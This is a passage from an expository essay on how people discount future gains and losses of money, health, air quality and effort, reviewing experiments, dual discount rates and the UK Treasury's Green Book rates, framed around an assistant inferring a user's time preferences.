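If dread grew in proportion to the loss, it would affect discounting equally for small and large bills. To test this, Hardisty and his colleagues asked 199 people to imagine that the tax office had made an error of $10 or $10,000, either in their favour or against them. Participants could receive or pay the money now, or a different amount in a year.

| Amount now | Equally good in a year | Yearly rate | People with a zero or negative rate |
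|---|---|---|---|
| Receive $10 | $16.60 | 51% | 2% |
| Receive $10,000 | $13,310 | 29% | 2% |
| Pay $10 | $9.42 | −6% | 78% |
| Pay $10,000 | $10,740 | 7% | 23% |

People discount large gains less than small ones, which is known as the magnitude effect, but they discount large losses more than small ones. Earlier experiments that Hardisty reviews had found no effect of amount for losses, but they did not allow negative discount rates. Sun and colleagues later found the same reversal. They asked 259 students to mark on a line when in the coming year they would prefer to lose some money. 46 percent chose to lose 10 yuan immediately, but only 11 percent chose to lose 10,000 yuan immediately. One reason students gave for losing the money early was "peace of mind".

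An assistant cannot reliably estimate the discount rate for a small loss by taking the rate for a large gain and adjusting it separately for amount and sign. In Hardisty's data, the rate for gains is 1.76 times as high at $10 as at $10,000. Multiplying the 7 percent rate for a $10,000 loss by 1.76 gives 12 percent for a $10 loss, but people's actual rate was minus 6 percent. Loewenstein and Prelec's model also cannot produce a negative rate.

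A model with a fixed cost for having a bill outstanding fits better. With a cost of $1.23 and a yearly return of 7.4 percent, it matches both figures for losses exactly, though two free numbers can always fit two answers. This cost is the counterpart for losses of the fixed cost that Benhabib and colleagues proposed for gains. It need not be an emotion, since someone may pay $10 now just to avoid having to remember the bill.

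But a cost of a dollar or two makes no difference to a bill for $10,000, and at that amount people still discount gains at 29 percent and losses at 7 percent. Something that grows with the stakes must explain the gap at large amounts. Dread may grow somewhat, since people dreaded the amputation more than a $50 fine, but these experiments don't show how much it grows with the amount of money.

### Is dread part of the discount rate?

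Someone who would rather pay $10 now than $9.42 in a year could have a discount function for losses that rises above 1. Pain next year would then matter more to her than the same pain today, while pleasure next year would still matter less than the same pleasure today. She would need separate functions for good and bad experiences, so the one-function claim would be false.

Another view is that dread is part of the outcome. Waiting for the bill is itself a bad experience that lasts until the day she pays, and she can weigh it with the same discount function as everything else. Abdellaoui and colleagues take this view, writing that emotions such as dread have nothing to do with the structure of the discount function.

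The two accounts make different predictions over long periods. At a constant rate of minus 6 percent, she would pay $10 now to avoid paying $3 in twenty years, which is hard to believe. With a fixed cost of $1.23 and a return of 7.4 percent, she would accept a bill of up to about $37 in twenty years rather than pay $10 now. The accounts also differ when both dates are in the future. Hardisty describes an experiment by Christine Harris in which people chose the sooner of two losses if it was immediate, but the later one if both were some way off. With a constant negative rate, they would have chosen the sooner loss both times. A fixed cost applies equally to two future losses, so it cancels out, as it does for gains, and ordinary discounting then favours the later loss.

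So dread should probably be counted as part of the outcome, at least for small losses. This makes the one-function claim consistent with the evidence about bills, but also harder to test, because enough dread can reconcile almost any rate for losses with any rate for gains. In the $10,000 tax error, for example, a φ of 0.83 and a waiting cost of about $1,070 fit both answers if people discount payments and bills by one function and dislike waiting a year for either equally. The underlying discount rate would then be 20 percent, which is neither of the rates Hardisty measured. Researchers would have to measure separately whether a year of waiting bothers people by $1,070, and a rating on a scale from −100 to 100 doesn't give an amount in dollars.

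The distinction matters when someone can remove the dread. According to the University of Bath, whose researcher Chris Dawson co-wrote the 2026 survey study, people may avoid medical screening because they dread a long wait for the result. Faster results would help them, but would do little for people who avoid screening because they care less about their future health.

The same goes for the user in the first section, who can pay her parking fine with $250 now or $300 in a year. If her discount rate for losses is 7 percent, paying $300 in a year is equivalent to paying $280 today, and the assistant should pay now. If her underlying rate is 20 percent and only dread makes it look lower, the later payment is equivalent to $250 today before counting the dread, so the two options are almost equal. She would then have reason to pay now only if the fine would bother her in the meantime, and it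 might not if she knew the assistant was taking care of it.

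## Money, air quality and health discounted by the same people

The user in the first section also has to decide when to have her knee operation, so her assistant needs to know how patient she is about her health. *Discounting Future Green* (Hardisty and Weber, 2009) reports three studies in which the same people answered questions about money and about their surroundings. One of the studies also asked them about health. The user's answer about $250 matches the average answer in the first study.

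Earlier researchers had reported that people discount environmental outcomes less than money. But they had typically compared environmental losses with monetary gains, so the sign effect could explain the difference. Real environmental changes also tend to come late, affect many people and have uncertain results. Hardisty and Weber tried to make the outcomes differ only in domain.

### Three studies

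In the money questions, participants imagined that they had won $250 in a lottery or received a $250 parking fine, and could instead receive or pay a different amount in a year. In the air questions, a temporary change planned to the county's emissions rules would make the air better or worse for 21 days starting now, or for a different number of days starting in a year. The delay was the same as for the money, and the change was just as definite. The researchers asked people to consider only their own preference. Some participants answered instead about better public transport and a strike by refuse collectors.

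Participants traded air quality only for air quality and money only for money, so nobody had to put a price on clean air. People disagree about whether it has one, and in a pretest with 180 people, those who thought nature should not be exchangeable for money valued the same change in air quality three to four times as highly as those who had no objection.

For each scenario, people made ten hypothetical choices between an immediate outcome and a later one that was about 0.9 to 1.6 times as large. The point where they switched from one to the other determined their discount rate, k. Hardisty and Weber recruited 442 people and excluded about a quarter, mostly for inconsistent answers, which left 65, 118 and 146 in the three studies.

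In the first study, the average k was 0.35 for gains of money and 0.45 for better air, but only 0.06 for losses of money and 0.08 for worse air. Just 31 people answered the air questions, so even a fairly large difference between money and air could have gone unnoticed.

For the second study, the researchers recruited people from the ten American postcode areas with the worst air and described air quality in points on the official index. They added a treatment that would bring 12 weeks of better health and an illness that would last 12 weeks. Each could start now, or start in a year and last for a different length of time. The table gives the average k, with the standard deviation in brackets.

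| Outcome | k for gains | k for losses | People with a zero or negative k for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.58 (0.77) | 0.07 (0.23) | 29% |
| Air quality | 0.45 (0.52) | 0.13 (0.37) | 25% |
| Health | 0.77 (0.88) | −0.01 (0.44) | 43% |

Participants valued 12 weeks of better health now as much as about 21 weeks of it a year later, but they considered 12 weeks of illness about equally bad now or a year later.

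Sign affected discounting much more than domain did. The gap between gains and losses averaged 0.54, compared with 0.15 between two domains with the same sign. But people discounted health gains significantly more than gains in money or air quality, and health losses significantly less than other losses. The gap between health gains and air quality gains, 0.32, was as wide as the gap between air quality gains and losses.

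Hardisty and Weber found no significant difference between discounting of money and air quality, but this doesn't show that people discount them alike. Judging from the spreads and correlations they report, the true k for money gains could be anywhere from 0.02 below to 0.28 above the k for air quality. The gaps between domains also look small beside an unintended rise in the average k for the same $250 lottery prize, from 0.35 in the first study to 0.58 in the second. Hardisty and Weber suggest that k rose because they had reversed the order of the choices in the list, or because the new participants had higher incomes.

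### Matching the value of the outcomes

Since people discount small amounts more steeply, a fair comparison needs outcomes of about equal value. In the first study, only 10 percent of people would have chosen the better air over $250, and people discounted air more steeply than money. In the second, 65 percent would have chosen the air, and people discounted it less steeply than money. The magnitude effect alone could produce this pattern. It can't explain the high rate for health gains, because 88 percent of people preferred the 12 weeks of better health to $250, which should have made the rate for health lower. If the two had been equally valuable, the gap between health and money would probably have been wider.

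In their third study, Hardisty and Weber matched the values of the money and the air. The lottery now paid $9 a day for 28 days, and the alternative was 28 days of better air. When asked to choose, 51 percent preferred the air. The daily payments also meant that the money, like the cleaner air, was spread over time instead of arriving all at once. Half the participants considered a delay of one year and half a delay of ten years. Again, discount rates for money and air did not differ significantly, and people discounted gains far more than losses.

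The participants wrote down what they had been thinking. A fifth mentioned interest or investment when writing about money, and nobody did when writing about air quality, although the discount rates were similar. Hardisty and Weber conclude that impatience and uncertainty about the future probably matter more than interest rates in both domains.

Some of the agreement between domains may come from the lists of choices. In the first study, the lists covered roughly the same proportional range for money and air, so someone who switched at the same row each time would get about the same k for both without thinking much about either. Question order also affected the results. In the first two studies, people discounted both gains and losses more steeply when the gains came first, and in the third they discounted more steeply in whichever scenario came first. Neither row switching nor question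 order explains the large gap between gains and losses, since everyone answered questions about both.

### Which rates go together

According to the one-trait claim, people who are impatient about money are also impatient about air quality and health. Averages can't show whether this is true, so the next table gives the correlations between people's discount rates in the three studies.

| Pair of rates | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
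|---|---|---|---|
| Money gains and air gains | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Money gains and health gains | – | 0.35 | – |
| Money losses and air losses | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Money losses and health losses | – | 0.39 | – |
| Money gains and money losses | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Air gains and air losses | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Health gains and health losses | – | 0.09 | – |

People who were impatient for money tended to be impatient for better air and better health. Most of the discount rates for losses were also correlated with each other, although the rates for money and air losses were not in the second study. But a person's rate for winning money barely predicted their rate for losing it.

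This seems to contradict Gretchen Chapman, whose work on health and money was Hardisty and Weber's starting point. She had found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 within a domain and only 0.1 to 0.4 between domains, and concluded that discounting depends on the domain. Hardisty and Weber point out that she had mostly studied gains, and that her high correlations came from repeating the same question with a different amount or delay. When she and her colleagues compared different health gains, the correlation was only about 0.4, hardly more than the 0.35 between health and money in the table. Hardisty and Weber therefore prefer the term "context-dependent discounting". A person's rates for two choices will be closer the more the choices have in common, and having the same sign matters more than having the same domain.

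The near-zero correlations between gains and losses are less damaging to the idea of a single underlying rate than they look. Suppose each person has an underlying rate a and also dislikes waiting for anything, good or bad, by an amount w. Her measured rate is then a + w for gains and a − w for losses. If a and w are unrelated, the covariance of the two measured rates is

var(a) − var(w),

which is zero when people differ from one another as much in w as in a. Two rates for gains share both a and w, so they correlate. This would fit most of the table, and it would also allow the strong correlation that Abdellaoui and colleagues found among their students, if w varied less there. However, nobody has measured a and w separately in these participants.

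Even the correlations between gains help little in predicting what one person wants. Suppose the assistant knows only that the user's k for money gains is 0.35. Using the averages and correlation from the second study, its best guess at her k for health gains is 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.82. If it knew nothing about her, it would guess 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.88.

### Food, drink, drugs and sex

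Odum, Becker and colleagues, in *Delay discounting of different outcomes* (2020), reviewed experiments in which people chose between sooner and later gains of money and of another good. To compare steepness, they used only studies with the same delays and matching amounts for both. They divided the k for the other good by the sum of the two ks, so 0.5 means that people discounted both equally. The result was above 0.5 in 98 percent of comparisons and averaged 0.76, which corresponds to a k about three times the k for money. Studies that measured steepness by the area under the discount curve found a smaller difference in the same direction.

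The reviewers also collected 86 correlations between how steeply people discount money and how steeply they discount another good. All but three were positive, and the average was 0.35. The correlation with money was strongest for drugs, where the average was probably between 0.39 and 0.74, and weakest for sex, where it was between 0.04 and 0.26. For health and freedom, which the reviewers grouped together, it was between 0.10 and 0.42.

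This resembles the first section's example of money and beer, but the correlation in real data is much weaker, and unreliable answers are only a small part of the reason. Odum and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.91 when people repeated the same test after a week and 0.72 after two years. If each measure has a reliability of about 0.8, perfect measurement would raise a correlation of 0.35 only to 0.44.

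*How many impulsivities?* (2013), a review, concludes instead that there may be several kinds of impulsivity, because it finds that people's discounting of money is uncorrelated with their discounting of health or of real rewards consumed on the spot. Responding to similar arguments, Odum and colleagues argue that some of the supporting experiments were too small. Two that they discuss had 20 and 21 participants, but it takes about 60 to detect a correlation of 0.35 reliably. The larger body of evidence favours a weak common trait.

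The steeper discounting of food and drugs is harder to interpret, because several causes have nothing to do with how much people care about the future:

- People can have enough of a food. Even when neither option involves a delay, they choose the larger amount less consistently for food than for money. Someone who can enjoy only five pizzas loses nothing by taking five now instead of ten next month.
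- Experimenters often describe goods in vague units such as servings. When Odum and her colleagues offered money in "handfuls of quarters", people discounted it more steeply than dollars. They even chose the smaller of two immediate amounts in 24 of 240 choices, compared with 2 of 240 when the amounts were in dollars.
- People may expect to want the good less by the time it arrives. Seventy percent of American smokers want to quit, so a promise of cigarettes next year is worth little to them.
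- The good itself may lose value. Food spoils, but during a period of economic instability in Thailand, people discounted 100 kilos of rice less steeply than 2,000 baht, probably because rice keeps and inflation was eroding the money.

Odum and colleagues think falling desire and falling worth together may account for the difference between money and other goods. If they are right, people give less weight to future beer because they expect less well-being from it, and a single discount function over well-being could still produce both rates. In one experiment they describe, participants named what they would buy with each amount of money, such as dinner with friends or a tuition payment, and then discounted those purchases about as steeply as money. This is consistent with their explanation, but the questions also stated the price of each purchase, so people may have compared only the prices.

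Discount rates also differ within a domain. Rasmussen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discounted beer, candy and chips more steeply the more tempting they found them. They also report that some health treatments changed how patients discounted the relevant outcome, such as food, but not how they discounted money. An assistant that tracked only a user's finances could therefore miss a change in how she discounts other things.

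### Health without assumptions about utility

Hardisty and Weber's k for health assumes that 24 healthy weeks are worth exactly twice as much as 12. If each further week adds a little less value, people need more weeks to make up for a delay, and k comes out too high. The difference between money and health is sensitive to this assumption. If the value of a period of health rises with the 0.8 power of its length, so that doubling the length multiplies the value by 1.74, then k for the average trade-off of 12 weeks for 21.2 falls from 0.77 to 0.58, the same as the k for money gains. *Time for Tea*, by Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues, measured how people in India discounted money and tea. It likewise found that discount rates from the usual methods were related to the curvature of people's utility, while rates from a method designed to avoid this problem were not.

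Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, used a method that needs no assumption about the shape of utility. Professional interviewers visited 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region and asked them to imagine 20 years of mild but constant back pain. A treatment could remove the pain either for the first t years or for the remaining years, and the interviewers looked for the t at which both were equally good. Let C be the share of the total weight of the 20 years that falls in the first t years. The two options are equally good when

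C·U(healthy) + (1 − C)·U(pain) = C·U(pain) + (1 − C)·U(healthy).

If health is better than pain by any amount, this holds only if C is one half. Someone who doesn't discount will choose a t of 10 years. At a constant discount rate of 2.2 percent a year, t is about 8.9 years, and at 6.5 percent it is about 7. In further questions, people divided each half in the same way. For money, they imagined having 20 percent more purchasing power in either the first years or the last.

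The median rates were 2.2 percent a year for health and 6.5 percent for money, so people discounted health gains less than money, the opposite of what Hardisty and Weber had found. About 44 percent of participants had a negative rate for health, and 30 percent had one for money. These participants may have wanted outcomes to improve over time, as people often do, and the method can't separate that preference from a negative rate.

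Attema and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.22 between people's discount rates for money and health. Ignoring ties, this means that if one of two randomly chosen people discounts money more, there is about a 61 percent chance that she also discounts health more. If the rates followed a normal distribution, this would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.34, close to those in Hardisty and Weber's second study and the review by Odum and colleagues. The two experiments on health therefore found similar correlations between the rates for money and health, although they differed on which outcome people discount more.

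Besides curvature, the different questions could also explain the disagreement. Hardisty and Weber asked about a few weeks of health after a one-year delay, while Attema and colleagues asked about years of mild pain spread over two decades. A person might want prompt relief from a bad illness but not mind which decade is free of backache. The answers in Paris were also hypothetical and given in whole years, which is a coarse measure when the typical answers for health and money differ by only about two years.

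Yadee, Permsuwan and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting money and health effects from communicable and noncommunicable diseases in Thailand*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 people in and around Chiang Mai. Their median rates were 1.3 percent for health and 6.2 percent for money, with a tau of 0.20. When they estimated the rates, the Thai researchers left out people with extreme answers, who made up 48 percent of the sample for money and 62 percent for health, and this makes the match with Paris less impressive. The health rate was 2.4 percent when the illness was COVID-19 and 0.7 percent when it came from air pollution, but a direct comparison of the answers found no significant difference between the two scenarios.

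Public bodies also disagree about whether to discount health and money at the same rate. Yadee and colleagues note that NICE, which assesses treatments in England, discounts both costs and health benefits at 3.5 percent, while its Dutch counterpart recommends about 4 percent for costs and 1.5 percent for health. An AI working for either body could use its published rates, whether or not they match patients' preferences.

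### Domain with sign and amount held fixed

For gains of similar size, people discount food, drink and drugs more steeply than money in nearly every experiment. But Hardisty and Weber's third study found no reliable difference between air quality and money when sign, value and delay were matched. Ioannou and Sadeh's *Time Preferences And Risk Aversion* (2015) also found none between real money and real bee-friendly plants of similar value, although later experimenters using real stakes have reported a difference.

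The result may depend on what people value in the environment. In *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, Gong, Krantz and Weber asked Americans and Chinese about an environment they could use and about one they valued only for its existence. Participants discounted the environment's use more than money, but its existence about as much as money. Hardisty and Weber asked about a few weeks of local air, which participants would breathe themselves, and both authors acknowledge that their results probably don't carry over to most real environmental outcomes, which affect many people over a long time.

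Even the effect of sign may depend on the domain. In *Outcome- and Sign-Dependent Time Preferences* (Yamamoto, Shiba and Hanaki, 2024), every choice had real consequences, and participants paid monetary losses from money they had earned beforehand. With money, people were more impatient about gains than about losses, as usual. With work, the effect reversed, and they were more impatient about extra tasks than about being excused from tasks. Hardisty and Weber had found the usual sign effect for money, air quality and health, but the choices in their study were all hypothetical and none involved work.

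The assistant can't safely assume a typical health discount rate for the user's knee surgery. At Hardisty and Weber's average k for health gains, a year's wait for the better surgeon would be justified only if the result were 77 percent better. At the median rate in Paris, an improvement of just over 2 percent would be enough, and for many Parisians the assistant should wait even if the result were no better. Since the user's choices about money hardly narrow this range, the assistant has to ask her about her health.

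## How work, money and nature can have different rates under one time preference

If the user discounts money at 35 percent a year and her health at 2 percent, she may still give future well-being the same weight whether it comes from money or health. Her rates are measured by comparing outcomes, not the well-being they bring. That well-being depends on when she can use an outcome and how much of the same good she will have by then, and both can differ between goods.

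### Payments are not consumption

Money adds to a person's consumption only when she spends it, and she can often choose when to do that. So if she earns 3 percent on her savings, she should take any safe offer that pays more, however impatient she is. Suppose she wants to spend $250 today and can have either $250 now or $260 in a year. She can choose the $260 and spend $250 from her savings today. In a year, the withdrawal will have reduced her savings by $257.50, including lost interest, so the $260 leaves her $2.50 ahead. Her impatience shows in the withdrawal, but an experimenter sees only her choice between the payments, which shows only that the offer returns more than her savings account.

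The date of a small payment may hardly affect when a person consumes anything. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a 20-year-old who spread a $100 windfall over her lifetime would spend about $5 more a year, or roughly a penny a day. Yet nearly 90 percent of the 222 papers they found in a search of the literature up to 2014 assumed that people consume a reward when they receive it.

Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings. According to Cohen and colleagues, Cubitt and Read showed in 2007 that a measured rate between those two interest rates need not be the person's own discount rate, because someone who takes the earlier payment can still spread it over both dates. The economists Coller and Williams had argued in 1999 that a rate in this range is the person's own. On their view, if someone saves at 3 percent and borrows at 20, an answer of 12 percent would be her discount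 rate.

To see how much this can matter, suppose she has no other money for this week or next, cannot borrow and earns no interest. Her well-being in each week is the square root of what she spends, and she gives next week's well-being a weight of 0.9. If she had to spend each payment in the week it came, she would prefer $20 next week, worth 0.9 × √20 = 4.02, to $15 now, worth √15 = 3.87. But she can keep some of the $15. If she spends $8.29 this week and $6.71 next week, the total is 5.21, so she takes the $15. She would give it up only for about $33.50 next week. That looks like a rate of 123 percent a week, although she discounts well-being by 11 percent. (The example is extreme, since people with other income gain much less from spreading a small payment.)

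Nobody can trade, save or bank health like money, as the health economist Hayden Holmes remarks in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. A person's choice about when to have a healthy month is therefore better evidence of when she wants to be healthy than her choice about when to receive a payment is of when she wants to consume.

### How people treat the payments

Participants in experiments don't all follow the market rate. Matousek and colleagues found an average rate of 33 percent, far above what savings accounts pay, and someone who used her bank's interest rate would show neither a magnitude effect nor a sign effect. But there is good evidence that the rates measured in experiments reflect people's finances as well as their patience.

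Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales gave participants a choice between a cheque now and a larger one in two weeks. Cohen and colleagues report that more than half of those who took the smaller cheque waited over two weeks to cash it, by which time they could have had the larger one. Some may have taken the smaller cheque because they doubted that the later one would come, or because they liked having one in hand, and neither reason is a preference for consuming sooner.

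Krupka and Stephens studied answers that 1,194 people gave to questions about earlier and later money between 1972 and 1974. Measured discount rates rose by 35 percentage points over that period, but a household's rate fell when its finances improved. So many people are unlikely to have become so much less patient in two years, and Krupka and Stephens attribute the rise to inflation and tighter household finances. American inflation rose by only about 8 points, so if they are right, most of the increase must come from something other than compensation for rising prices.

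The clearest comparison comes from Carvalho, Meier and Wang, who asked people on low incomes to make choices about money and about real work. The participants' bias towards immediate money differed before and after payday, but Cohen and colleagues report no significant difference in their choices about work. Being short of cash until payday gives people a reason to want money sooner, but not to change when they do a tedious task.

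Other evidence suggests that people spend money soon after they receive it. American households that received tax rebates of around $1,000 in 2008 spent about 65 percent of the money within three months. People who spread windfalls over a lifetime would have spent almost none of it in that time. In an earlier Danish study, Andersen and colleagues found that their model fitted best if people consumed payments on the day they arrived. However, they had measured the curvature of utility by assuming that people also consumed lottery winnings at once, so the test was not independent of that assumption. People probably spend experimental payments over weeks or months.

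Researchers can estimate time preference without offering payments, by looking at what households spend at different ages. Gourinchas and Parker did this and found a discount rate of about 5 percent a year. Lawrance found 12 percent for rich, college-educated white families and 19 percent for poor non-white families without a college education, but Cohen and colleagues point out that Lawrance did not account for differences in income growth. Spending records are therefore also an imperfect measure of patience. Still, the lower estimates suggest that someone can demand 33 percent for waiting in an experiment while discounting next year's well-being by much less.

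### Money and effort in one experiment

Households often hold retirement savings and credit card debt at the same time, which is odd for someone with a single constant discount rate. Economists often explain it with present bias, an extra preference for the present over every later date. In the notation used above for the discount function,

φ(0) = 1, and φ(t) = β/(1 + ρ)^t for every later t.

If β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. If β is 0.9, all future well-being loses a tenth of its weight at once, and after that the weight declines at the constant rate ρ. Laibson and colleagues estimated a β of 0.50 and a yearly discount factor of 0.96 from household savings and debts.

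*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013; published in a journal in 2015) measured β for money and for effort. Participants divided dull computer tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The terms varied, so putting off one task could mean doing more or less than one later. Participants made these decisions in advance, then again on the day the earlier work was due. In a companion study, participants divided money between dates.

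Comparing the decisions made in advance with those made on the day isolates β. When both dates are in the future, β multiplies the disutility of work on both and cancels out. Once the first date arrives, β multiplies only the disutility of the later work, so a present-biased person moves tasks to the later date. The experimenters estimated curvature separately for money and effort, using much the same method as the Tilburg researchers.

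Augenblick and colleagues put β at about 0.97 for money and 0.90 for effort. Suppose the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the square of the number of tasks, and someone has 60 tasks to divide between two days on equal terms. If she doesn't otherwise discount, she plans 30 for each day. When the first day arrives, a β of 0.90 leads her to do 28.4 and leave 31.6 for the second. With a β of 0.97, she would put off only about half a task.

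A person with one discount function and a β of 0.90 could produce both estimates. She bears the effort on the day she works, so her choices about work reveal the full bias. A payment today hardly changes what she consumes today, so her choices about money reveal little of it. The two estimates don't prove that people have a single discount function, because a person with separate functions for money and work could make the same choices. The payday study makes a single function more plausible, since only the choices about money changed with people's finances.

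The estimates measure how people weigh the present against all later dates, and don't show that people have a higher long-run discount rate for work. A β of 0.90 reduces the weight of next week and the weight of a week ten years from now by the same tenth. As a continuous yearly rate, that reduction is 548 percent over one week and 1 percent over ten years. For a β of 0.97, the figures are 158 and 0.3 percent. An assistant that annualised a choice about this week's chores would get a rate far too high to use for a pension.

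People also show present bias for other things they consume right away. McClure and colleagues offered thirsty participants less juice sooner or more juice five minutes later. About 40 percent took the earlier juice when it was available immediately, 30 percent when it was ten minutes away and 20 percent when it was twenty minutes away. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose an unhealthy snack 51 percent of the time when choosing for the following week, but 83 percent when they were about to eat it.

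People also postpone work for reasons other than time preference. In a later experiment with real tasks, the economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors rejected the idea that present bias is the only source of such reversals. Their results are also consistent with optimism. Someone who expects more free time next week than she will have puts work off because of a mistaken belief, which better information could correct.

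The size of the bias also depends on the method. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when a choice was certain to be carried out. Experimenters usually carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so they may underestimate present bias for work people definitely have to do. A β of 0.90 is therefore a poor default for an individual user, even though the difference between effort and money is informative.

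### Goods that become scarce at different speeds

Rates can differ even without banks or present bias, because a person will have more of some goods in the future and less of others. An extra dollar adds less to her well-being if she is richer by the time it arrives, while an extra hectare of forest adds more if most of the forest has gone.

Economists usually work this out for a whole society. Let C be consumption and E environmental quality, and suppose society values each year's well-being U(C, E) with one discount rate ρ, which they call the rate of pure time preference. As Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, set out, the value today of one more unit of consumption in year t is its effect on well-being in that year, multiplied by the weight of that year. This value falls at the yearly rate

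r_C = ρ + η_CC·g_C + η_CE·g_E,

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of consumption and the environment. The number η_CC is the percentage by which an extra unit of consumption loses value when consumption rises by 1 percent, and η_CE is the percentage by which it loses value when environmental quality rises by 1 percent. For an extra unit of environmental quality, the rate is

r_E = ρ + η_EE·g_E + η_EC·g_C.

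These are the dual discount rates. They contain the same ρ and differ only in how quickly each good becomes more or less valuable.

In a simple case, U = ln C + ln E, so η_CC and η_EE are both 1, and the amount of one good doesn't affect the value of the other. If ρ is 1 percent, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and the environment shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, then the discount rates are 3 percent for consumption and 0.5 percent for the environment. The table shows where the difference comes from over 35 years.

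| | Consumption | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of well-being in year 35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Well-being from an extra unit, compared with today | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Present value of that unit, compared with a unit today | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The same calculation can use a single discount rate and a changing price. In year 35, a unit of environmental quality is worth 2.4 times as much consumption as it is now (1.19/0.50). If a wood provides benefits worth $100 a year today, they will be worth $240 in year 35. Discounting that $240 at the 3 percent rate for consumption gives $84 today, the same as discounting $100 at 0.5 percent. Venmans and Groom credit Weikard and Zhu with showing that the gap between the two rates equals the yearly rise in the relative price of environmental quality.

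Growth of a few percent a year can explain a gap of a few percentage points between discount rates, but not one as wide as the 32 points Hardisty and Weber found between private rates for health and air quality over a single year.

Two different rates also don't establish that people have a single ρ. Rates of 3 and 0.5 percent would also fit a case with no growth, where people had a different pure rate for each good. Telling these explanations apart requires questions in which the growth rates change.

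### An experiment with social planners

For *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment*, Disque, Drupp and Groom (2026) recruited 441 students in Hamburg, Bremen and Exeter and asked each to act as a planner choosing between public projects with benefits now or later. The environmental benefit was forest for some students and air quality for others. Consumption and the environment could each stay constant, grow or shrink, which made nine scenarios. In every scenario, students chose between consumption projects and between environmental projects.

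When neither consumption nor the environment changes, growth drops out of both equations, so ρ can be estimated directly from people's choices. Comparing these choices with those made when only consumption grows gives η_CC and η_EC. The scenarios in which the environment changes give the other two η values. Combined with growth forecasts of 1.82 percent for consumption and −0.135 percent for the environment, these estimates give the following discount rates.

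| Good | Pure rate | Effect of its own growth | Effect of the other good's growth | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 3.84 | 1.14 × 1.82 = 2.07 | 0.17 × (−0.135) = −0.02 | 5.89% |
| Environment | 3.84 | 0.84 × (−0.135) = −0.11 | 0.34 × 1.82 = 0.62 | 4.35% |

The gap is about 1.5 percentage points, which over 50 years gives an environmental benefit roughly twice the weight of a consumption benefit with the same value today. Most of the gap arises because people expect to be richer. The environment shrinks too slowly in this forecast to make much difference. A government that ignored the environment's effect on well-being would calculate a rate of 5.91 percent, which is almost exactly right for consumption but about 1.5 points too high for nature.

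Disque and colleagues also let the pure rate differ between the goods, and their estimate for the environment was only 0.17 points lower. This supports a single time preference better than the gap itself does, because their questions could have detected two different time preferences.

Still, the planners didn't behave quite as the theory assumes. Disque and colleagues found that the estimates depended on whether goods were growing or shrinking, which they interpret as loss aversion. Allowing for this lowers both discount rates. They also rejected central assumptions of the utility function economists normally use in such calculations. The 1.5 points are therefore an approximation for one forecast. A forecast with steeper environmental decline could change both the estimates and the growth rates in the formula.

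An earlier experiment by Venmans and Groom had similar difficulties. Its 363 respondents chose between projects affecting forests, air or soil. The estimate of η_EE was 1.4 when the environment was improving over time, 2.0 when it was getting worse, and 2.9 when respondents compared regions at the same date. Questions about losses gave a lower pure rate than questions about gains. Venmans and Groom concluded that no single version of the formula describes these judgements. The level of the pure rate is also uncertain. Disque and colleagues compare their 3.84 percent with 0.88 percent from the earlier study, a difference twice as large as the gap between their two goods.

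All these answers are hypothetical judgements about what society should do. A student may think a planner should treat generations equally and still spend her own wages as soon as she gets them. Her answers are evidence about the rate a public body might adopt, but not about how she would trade her own clean air this year against next year's.

### The British Treasury's rates

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British government's manual for appraising projects, applies the same reasoning. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the supplementary guidance published in February, the standard rate was 3.5 percent a year after inflation, made up of 0.5 percent for pure time preference, 1 percent for catastrophic and similar risks, and 2 percent because people would be richer. The rate for health was 1.5 percent, without the 2 percent, because an extra year of life does not bring less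 well-being when incomes rise. A health benefit 30 years away therefore counted for 64 percent of its present value and other benefits for 36 percent, although both rates included the same 0.5 percent for time preference.

The Treasury had already appointed two economists in December 2025 to review its approach. In June 2026, their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended one rate of 3 percent for ordinary projects, including health and environmental ones. It recommended converting health benefits into money before discounting them, at a price that rises as people become richer. With the old 3.5 percent rate and a price rising by 2 percent a year, this gives almost the same result as the separate health rate. A health benefit worth £1,000 today would be priced at £1,811 in 30 years and discounted to £645, compared with £640 under the health rate.

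Freeman and Groom also recommended raising the price put on nature's services over time instead of using a special discount rate for the environment, in line with an earlier Treasury review. By default, this price would grow as fast as income. The approach works only where more consumption can make up for the loss of those services. For things that nothing can replace, they recommended other methods, such as estimating the cost of meeting a legal target for biodiversity.

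Their 3 percent includes the same 0.5 percent for pure time preference as the old rate. It is lower because they expect less growth and now allow for economic disasters. They keep the 1 percent for risk but justify it differently. For projects that pay off mainly when society is in trouble, such as preparations for a pandemic, they recommend 1.5 percent with the same time preference, because help is worth more when people are poor.

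The government has since cut the headline rate to 3 percent. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and the Treasury revised the Green Book on 28 October. Anyone who appraises a hospital, including an AI working for a ministry, needs to know whether a rate already allows for rising incomes. Combining the old 1.5 percent health rate with a price that rises by 2 percent a year would count the same growth twice, making the £1,000 health benefit appear to be worth £1,159 if it were delayed by 30 years.

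## Learning time preference from behaviour when one rate is assumed

An AI working for a ministry can look up the official discount rate, but an assistant acting for one person usually has to infer that person's rate from their behaviour. The standard tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning, but the people who build programs that use it mostly choose a single discount rate in advance.

### How the method works

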